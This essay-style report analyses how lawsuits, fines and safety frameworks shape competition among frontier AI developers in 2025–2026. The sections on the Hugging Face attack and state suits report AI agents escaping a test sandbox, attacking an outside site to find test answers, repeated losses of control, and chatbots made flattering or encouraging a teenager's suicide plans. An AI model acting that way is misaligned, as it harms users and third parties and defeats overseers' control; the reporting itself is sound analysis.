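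If Apple wins, a judge could delay or restrict OpenAI's devices. OpenAI cares enough about this business that it excluded consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights to its technology when the two companies revised their agreement (Fortune, 2025). But the devices don't directly affect how capable OpenAI's models are, and Apple is not a frontier developer, so the case matters to the race mainly through the money and customers the devices might bring OpenAI.

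### The fight over the iPhone

Musk's companies used antitrust law to challenge a different advantage, the 2024 agreement under which Apple built ChatGPT into its phones' software. X Corp, which runs Musk's social network, and xAI claimed that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). A chatbot that comes with a phone can reach people who would not otherwise look for one, and their requests may help its developer improve the next model.

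To win this kind of case, a plaintiff usually has to show that an agreement harmed competition in the market as a whole, for example by shutting competitors out of a large part of it. Showing that the agreement helped OpenAI isn't enough. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for a new version of Siri, which suggests that ChatGPT's place on the iPhone did not keep all competitors out.

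Musk's companies settled with Apple on September 14, 2026, but kept their claims against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI quickly asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to those claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

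The settlement could leave OpenAI with more to pay if it loses. American antitrust law triples the damages, and a company found to have taken part in a conspiracy can be liable for all the harm the conspiracy caused. The court would subtract whatever Apple has already paid, but OpenAI could not make Apple contribute more.

### Has any suit moved a developer's place in the race?

None of the four suits has clearly changed the race for capabilities. OpenAI had been fighting Musk in court for more than two years when it shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. It has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, but Anthropic is not a party to any of the cases. xAI fell about eight months behind the leader while it was suing OpenAI in two courts. Its lawsuits did not slow OpenAI enough to prevent that gap, and they gave xAI nothing that would help it train a better model. They may have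 distracted xAI's managers, but there is no public evidence that they caused its decline.

Some effects would be hard to see from outside, such as a developer deciding not to hire an engineer because it feared a lawsuit. But the developers' models have stayed close in capability, and Lin's ruling should make companies in California less afraid to hire from one another.

A suit would be more likely to change the developers' ranking if a judge stopped one of them from raising money, releasing a product or using a particular method. No judge has yet done this to OpenAI in these cases. OpenAI might still lose iPhone customers because of the remaining antitrust claims, and Apple's suit might delay OpenAI's devices, but neither case threatens OpenAI's ability to train models unless the damages are very large.

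## Do copyright claims decide who can afford to compete?

The lawsuits between competitors have cost OpenAI little so far, but copyright owners can ask for sums large enough to bankrupt a developer. They also keep bringing new cases. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

To train a model on a book, a developer has to copy the book, usually several times, as it downloads or scans the text, cleans it and breaks it into tokens. American copyright law gives the owner control over copying, even if no person reads the copies. The finished model may also reproduce passages, which can be a separate infringement.

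Developers' main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor depends largely on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work. Judges have no formula for combining the four factors, so they can agree about the facts and still disagree about the result.

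If the defence fails, the copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of proving financial loss. The court sets a sum for each work, usually between $750 and $30,000, however many copies the defendant made. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the minimum can fall to $200 for an innocent mistake. Only works registered with the US Copyright Office in time qualify. These rules suit cases where someone copied a few films better than cases about frontier models, which are trained on millions of works.

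### How Anthropic came to owe $1.5 billion

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the company got its books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate collection called Books3, and that June he copied about five million files from another, Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, skipping those it already had. It began buying and scanning printed books in 2024. Its models had become worse when it stopped training on the pirated copies, so the books were valuable.

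Competition does not obviously explain the piracy. All three downloads happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic started paying for books after the race had become much more intense. The threat of lawsuits may have had more to do with that change, since authors began suing AI developers in 2023.

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (June 2025) treats the copies Anthropic used for training separately from the copies it kept in a permanent library. ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* lists three holdings. Training on the books was fair use because it was "spectacularly" transformative. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company then discarded. Keeping pirated books in the library was not fair use. Anthropic could go on training on books, but it faced a trial over how it had acquired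 them.

The three authors who sued Anthropic could not have threatened it on their own, because their six books were worth at most $900,000 in statutory damages. In July, Alsup let them sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to a timely registered book in the two larger pirate collections. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) explains that such class actions had been rare in intellectual property cases, partly because each work raises its own questions. This case was easier because Anthropic had catalogued the pirated files by ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book, and the authors could use the same numbers to find copyright registrations.

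Nobody yet knew how many works the class would contain. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic faces potential business ending liability in statutory damages* (2025) calculated scenarios in which statutory damages came close to a trillion dollars. Removing duplicates and books that didn't qualify reduced the seven million files to a final list of just over 482,000 books.

| Amount per book | Basis | Total for 482,000 books |
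|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Class certification therefore multiplied Anthropic's maximum possible loss by about 80,000, even though its conduct was the same. In a motion to pause the case, Anthropic (2025) said it might have to settle "regardless of the strength of its case". JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* reports that Alsup had rejected the argument that the damages were too large for a class action.

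Anthropic might not have been able to appeal after a loss either. A defendant normally has to post a bond covering the award, or the winner can start collecting while the appeal continues. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company was "very unlikely" to get a bond for the maximum award, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*. Anthropic could have gone bankrupt over a verdict that an appeals court might later have reversed.

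The settlement was still a fairly good deal for Anthropic. It paid about 2% of the maximum statutory damages and four times the ordinary minimum, after a judge had ruled against its main defence on the pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026, by which time owners had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

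By mid-2025, Anthropic had raised $15 billion in total and expected no more than $5 billion in revenue that year. The $1.5 billion settlement equalled a tenth of the money it had raised, and the maximum award of $72 billion would have been almost five times that money. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1.5 billion every eight days, and the maximum award would now be less than a third of its cash and short-term investments.

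A developer that copies early and grows quickly can therefore pay for its data years later, out of far larger revenue, and one that fails may never pay. A company that waited for permission in 2021 would have had worse models while investors were choosing whom to back, so the settlement may do little to discourage developers from taking similar shortcuts.

### What other courts have decided

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for a developer, Meta, which thirteen authors had sued. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to the market, and they had offered no evidence of it. But Chhabria thought that better-prepared authors would often win on a theory called market dilution, because a model can flood the market with books that compete with the ones it was trained on.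 Alsup had rejected this theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competition for authors.

Meta also faces claims over how it obtained books. In a related case, a jury will hear the publisher Entrepreneur Media's piracy claims in May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a search engine for lawyers on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes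 was not fair, because it served a very similar purpose and Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

The Ross decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and Ross's system only returned passages from judicial opinions. The developer of a chatbot that writes new text has a stronger argument that its use is transformative. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect copyright owners to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. News publishers can argue that a chatbot that answers questions about today's news competes with a newspaper much as Ross competed with Westlaw.

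That argument is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial. He has not yet ruled. The Justice Department supports the two companies' fair use defense (*DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, Law360). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It told Stein that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If he agrees, OpenAI could win on training and still have to pay for the news that ChatGPT looks up.

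*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Damages would be $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum, or about $34 billion at the price Anthropic paid per book, which is a quarter of OpenAI's reported cash. The total could be much lower because some works may not qualify. A compilation also counts as a single work under the statute, so the parties could dispute whether to count articles or whole newspaper issues. Microsoft could also pay part of any award.

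Music publishers have sued Anthropic twice. In March 2025 a judge refused to bar it from training on their song lyrics while the first case continued, because the publishers had not shown harm that money couldn't repair. The second suit, filed in January 2026, accuses Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs. The publishers say damages could exceed $3 billion. The Bartz settlement was half that amount and covered about 24 times as many works.

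European courts don't apply American fair use. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, because ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model's weights did not contain copies.

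### What permission costs

Developers have also bought licences, and Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, keeps a running list of news publishers' deals and lawsuits. Most prices are secret. The press has reported a few:

| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit, Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
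| *The New York Times*, Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, shared with the author |

At HarperCollins' price, licensing the 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement for three years would cost $2.4 billion. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can instead buy one copy of each book and scan it. At an illustrative $20 per book, that would cost less than $10 million. The cost of entering the market therefore depends heavily on whether appeals courts agree with Alsup, and none has yet ruled on training a generative model.

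### Do these costs protect the leaders?

Critics worry that large settlements and licences keep out newcomers, because a small developer needs much the same books as a large one. A payment of $1.5 billion is about 1% of Alphabet's profit for 2025, but about three-quarters of what MiniMax raised from investors in July 2026. Anthropic described itself to the court as "the smallest one of the many companies" building language models with the same books. Google and Meta also have their own data, from YouTube and social networks, that a start-up can't collect.

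Even a developer that can afford a license may be refused one. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor, as the ABA Journal reports. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own AI search function. Ross closed in January 2021, saying that the lawsuit had prevented it from raising money. The cost and uncertainty of the case were enough to force Ross out of the market four years before the trial judge ruled decisively against it.

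Ross, though, needed one company's data for one specialised product. A frontier developer can replace one publisher's books with another's, and its largest expense is compute. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter, so the Bartz settlement equals two weeks of that spending. A newcomer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to buy and scan books. Start-ups with less money can build on an open-weight model instead of training their own from scratch. Copyright looks like a serious barrier in narrow markets such as legal research, but a minor one at the frontier unless courts require licences for nearly everything.

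Statutory damages grow with the number of works copied, but not with the developer's revenue or compute. A developer that has paid for copying a library owes no more in statutory damages for that copying if the company later becomes ten times larger. This weakens the opposing claim that copyright slows the leaders because those who copy the most pay the most. Licences priced by how often a model uses a work would be closer to a tax on scale, but most of the deals in the table are for fixed sums.

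A court order to destroy a model could slow a leading developer much more than having to pay damages. *The New York Times* asked in its complaint for the destruction of models trained on its articles. Retraining a flagship model without those articles could take months, longer than most developers now hold the lead. No American court has ordered a frontier developer to destroy a model. A judge may hesitate to do so when hundreds of millions of people use the product, especially if money can compensate the copyright owners.

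### Developers beyond the reach of American courts

American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. Owners can still sue a foreign developer over what its service shows to American users, as Disney and two other studios did in September 2025, when they accused MiniMax of copying their characters. Collecting damages is harder if the developer keeps few assets in the United States. Japan and Singapore also have broad copyright exceptions that permit much of the copying involved in AI training.

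President Trump made this argument in July 2025, when he said American companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book because China doesn't. The disadvantage would be modest for the leading developers. If Anthropic had to license the 482,000 books at HarperCollins' price, it would pay $0.8 billion a year, about 2% of what it now spends on compute. Licences for news, music, images and computer code would add to that, and a smaller American developer would find the cost much harder to afford.

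Open-weight models are harder to control, because a court can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. However, American customers often use Chinese models through American hosts such as Fireworks. The Munich court held that a model's weights contain copies of the works it has memorised. If so, a host copies those works whenever it installs the model. A copyright owner who could not collect from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot might sue the host instead, but only if American judges agree with the Munich court.

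## Do lawsuits over harm make haste more expensive?

Lawsuits over injuries should give a developer a financial reason to delay a release, because another month of testing might prevent both the injury and the lawsuit. How strong that reason is depends on how much the developer earns by releasing early, how often victims win, and whether the developer could pay the damages. Testing the finished model doesn't reduce copyright damages in the same way, because a developer owes those for how it got its data.

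### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that releasing a model early earns a developer an extra *G* but raises the chance of an accident by *p*. If the accident happens, a court holds the developer liable with probability *q* and orders it to pay damages *D*. The developer should expect its haste to cost *p* × *q* × *D*. If it cares only about money, it waits when that cost is more than *G*.

In the earlier example of a model held back on rented chips, a three-month delay cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion. If that delay made an accident one percentage point less likely, and victims won half the time, damages would have to exceed $240 billion for waiting to save money. A one-week delay would cost only about $92 million, so if a week of tests reduced the risk by as much, damages of about $18 billion would be enough. Lawsuits deter common injuries more easily. If an early release would injure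 1,000 people with claims worth $5 million each, and half of them won, the developer should expect to pay $2.5 billion, which would justify the full three-month delay.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. American courts use similar reasoning in negligence cases. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm even if it was careful. In theory, either rule leads companies to take every worthwhile precaution, as long as victims can find out who harmed them, sue and collect.

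Victims can't collect more than a company has, so the risk of harm beyond that amount gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It becomes less severe as a developer grows, but no developer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.

Many victims will never know whom to sue. Someone who loses money to a scam usually can't tell which model wrote the messages, or whether any model did. If only one victim in ten can prove the connection, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but the extra would be punitive damages, which courts reserve for outrageous conduct and which the US Supreme Court has said should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss.

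Other victims know who harmed them but have no claim. A shop that loses a day's sales because an AI agent disabled someone else's computers usually can't recover the money under negligence law. People who aren't born yet can't sue at all. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap by suing on behalf of the public.

Competition raises *G* because a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival. If the rival faces the same liability, it also has a reason to wait, and *G* falls again. Liability therefore works best when it applies to every developer.

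### A week to test GPT-4o

The first large group of injury suits concerns people who died or became delusional after long conversations with chatbots. In 2024 a family sued Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) says the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. At least in that court, the ruling removed a defence that could have been complete for the whole industry.

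In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, filed the first such suit against OpenAI. They said that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and encouraged his plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company responded that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately bypassed its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. In many American courts, a victim's own conduct can reduce the damages. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as replying that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

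The Raines also allege that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Families who sued that November alleged that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and ordered the release of GPT-4o for May 13, which left one week for tests that should have taken months (International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*). Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

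Some of the evidence predates the lawsuits. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had completed its tests for catastrophic risks in a week. An unnamed employee told the newspaper that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said that the schedule had been "squeezed", but that a week was enough to finish the tests. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its staff, but that it had not cut corners on safety.

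According to Gizmodo, Edelson expects to show a jury that the safety team objected and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned over the release. Sutskever left a day after the release, but he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so he had other reasons to go.

OpenAI probably rushed GPT-4o because of Google, but it is much less certain that the rush caused any deaths. The tests it reportedly squeezed into a week covered dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, not the effect of long conversations on a distressed teenager. The Raines themselves describe a different fault in their complaint. Tech Policy Press quotes their argument that OpenAI tests safety mostly with isolated prompts, although users are most vulnerable in long conversations. Three more months of the same tests might not have revealed the problem. OpenAI also had eleven months between the release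 and Adam Raine's death to find and fix it, with no launch date to meet.

A jury could still hold OpenAI liable without deciding whether it hurried. If the model's design was defective, strict liability applies no matter how long OpenAI tested it. Developers would then have a reason to test better, though not necessarily to release later.

### Nine states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety to win the AI "arms race" (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, 2026). The suit has ten counts, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). Florida repeats the allegation about GPT-4o's tests and also links ChatGPT to a shooting at Florida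 State University.

Florida can win its deception claims by showing that OpenAI misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death, so these claims are easier to prove than most families' claims. Florida also sued Altman personally. An executive who might have to pay damages himself has a stronger reason to listen to the safety team than one whose company can treat them as a business expense.

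Eight more states sued separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and of hiding the risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A company facing nine state lawsuits would naturally prefer a general law, but its point about competition is sound because its rivals also sell chatbots that can flatter people.

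Most of the eight states' demands concern the product, such as stronger protections for users. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it could demonstrate that the models were aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to demonstrate this reliably, so such an order could stop OpenAI from automating its research while Anthropic and Google continued automating theirs. A judge is unlikely to grant it, because court orders normally have to match the violation the plaintiff proved, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with recursive self-improvement.

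States can win large sums in this kind of case. Before the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That is more than four months of OpenAI's revenue. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that states had won $942 million from Meta under consumer-protection law, presumably in a different case. That is a week of OpenAI's revenue.

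### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 agents then attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data.

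California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation in September and sued on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

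Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the other incidents may have been minor, but OpenAI gave investigators few details about them, so outsiders can't tell.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it suggests that OpenAI's culture was not the only cause.

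The racing models assume that the danger comes from releasing a model too early. Here the harm came from a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a later release date would not have prevented it. Developers often remove safeguards in such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be. If courts punish them whenever a test goes wrong, they may test less, unless courts also punish them for testing too little. A ruling that focused on weak containment and monitoring would avoid this problem. OpenAI would then have to spend more time building secure test environments before each experiment, which would slow its research as well as its releases.

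### Europe's first case under the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about these incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

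Formal proceedings could begin in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the decision may slip into January.

The companies would have a serious legal defence. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended its agents to reach the real world, so a court would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. The attack on Hugging Face also took place shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August.

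### How the penalties compare with revenue

A fine under the EU act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $138 million. That is 2.4% of the roughly $5.7 billion it now takes in each month.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The table compares these penalties with each company's current revenue, using Anthropic's third-quarter sales and OpenAI's annualised $50 billion.

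| Penalty | Developer and assumption | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | Anthropic, maximum | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act | Anthropic, 3% of 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| California, $2,500 per violation for each defendant | OpenAI, 80 violations, two defendants | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
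| Florida, up to $10,000 per violation | OpenAI, one million violations | $10 billion | 73 days |

The third row assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales only match its third, which would bring its 2026 revenue to about $50 billion. If the Commission imposed a fine in 2027, it would probably use the 2026 figure, and the maximum would be eleven times higher for the same conduct. In the earlier example, each day's delay cost Anthropic about $13 million. If a fine were certain, avoiding it would justify waiting only about ten days at $138 million, but more than three months at $1.5 billion. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has since more than doubled, so waiting now costs more too.

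As with copyright, the cost of the state suits depends far more on how a court counts violations than on the penalty for each. If California's courts treat each loss of control as one violation, the total would be trivial. But those courts have often counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, and OpenAI has millions of users in the state. One million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

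The RAISE Act's penalty is too small to affect a release date by itself. Its reporting rules may matter more, because an incident report gives customers, investors and other plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, and losing European customers for a few months could cost a developer much more than the maximum fine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

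Several changes came soon after lawsuits, but the order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused them.

| Change | Date | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls and alerts about distressed teenagers in ChatGPT | September 2025 | The Raines' suit in August, a letter from 44 attorneys general, work already under way |
| Limits on discussing suicide with users under 18 | September 2025 | The Raines' suit, a Senate hearing |
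| ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections | August 2026 | Florida's suit in June, private suits |
| More isolated test environments and more monitoring at OpenAI | August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face in July |
| No live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | October 2026 | Anthropic's discovery that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites |

The Raines' suit is the most likely to have changed a developer's behavior. The family had asked for parental controls, and OpenAI announced them within days. TechSpot also credits the suit with the limits on discussing suicide. OpenAI said at the time that it was already working on these protections, which could be true, but the suit probably made it finish them sooner.

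The changes were also weaker than the family wanted. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told senators that secrecy about such deaths should end. His *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025) cited a *Washington Post* columnist who had got around the new parental controls in minutes. The family had also asked for mandatory age verification. Nine months later, Florida alleged that the free version of ChatGPT still did not require it.

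ChatGPT for Teens came out two months before the eight states sued, so their suits can't have caused it, though OpenAI may have expected them. OpenAI also promised better containment before Bonta announced his investigation. The attack had embarrassed the company and given it a good reason to act. Still, a company that fears a lawsuit may improve its safeguards before anyone sues, as liability is supposed to encourage. The dates can't show how much of the improvement came from that fear.

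These changes did not include delaying a flagship model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three months after Florida sued, and GPT-6.2 in the same month that California sued. The lawsuits have so far led OpenAI to add protections for teenagers, but there is no public sign that they have slowed the race for capabilities. Such protections cost little compared with training a model, and they may help sales to parents and schools.

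### Insurers and shareholders

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because the insurer pays for the accident instead of the developer. It can also strengthen that effect if the insurer inspects the developer's safety work and charges more when the work is poor. Insurers have had trouble doing this for frontier AI because they have few past losses to base prices on, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

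In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about two days of OpenAI's current revenue. A month later the newspaper reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

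Such exclusions leave developers and their customers to bear more of their own losses. A bank that can't insure itself against an AI agent's mistakes may choose a more reliable model, or ask the developer to promise to cover the damage. Either choice would reward developers that test carefully. But if a developer without insurance went bankrupt, some of its victims would get nothing.

Shareholders can also sue if an accident shows that a developer misled them about its tests. A 10% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would cost its shareholders about $150 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum EU fine based on its 2025 revenue. A court would award only a fraction of that loss, but employees and founders who own shares would lose money even if nobody sued.

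Directors have a separate duty to monitor the main dangers in their company's business. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, and a Delaware judge let the case proceed partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors have the same duty. They need a working system for reporting dangers such as escaped agents to the board, and they must respond to its warnings. Directors who receive such a warning and decide in good faith to release a model anyway would be much harder to sue.

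## Has competition weakened safety commitments?

Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they promise to do when a model reaches certain thresholds. No law required the first frameworks, and each company could rewrite its own at any time.

If competition weakens safety commitments, we would expect developers to sometimes relax one and cite a rival as the reason, or to cut tests short because a rival is about to launch. If a developer held back a finished model despite losing sales, that would be evidence against the claim. A looser policy proves little by itself, because the company may have learned that an old rule didn't work.

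### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each level had its own requirements for security and testing. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of more capable models if it became able to build them before it could meet those requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

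In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a disaster that AI could help to stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Over the next two years Anthropic kept the promise to pause but changed many of the rules around it. In its log of those changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (getting a model to show everything it can do). In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities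 don't develop in distinct steps.

Two months later, Anthropic decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that so few employees could do this that the risk was small. Eight days after the change took effect, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. Anthropic didn't name any rival as a reason for the change, but the timing suggests it was also making the standard easier to meet before a launch.

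Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy's change log doesn't list this clause among the 2025 changes, so it probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite, within about a year of Anthropic refusing to use rivals as an excuse.

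### What replaced the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

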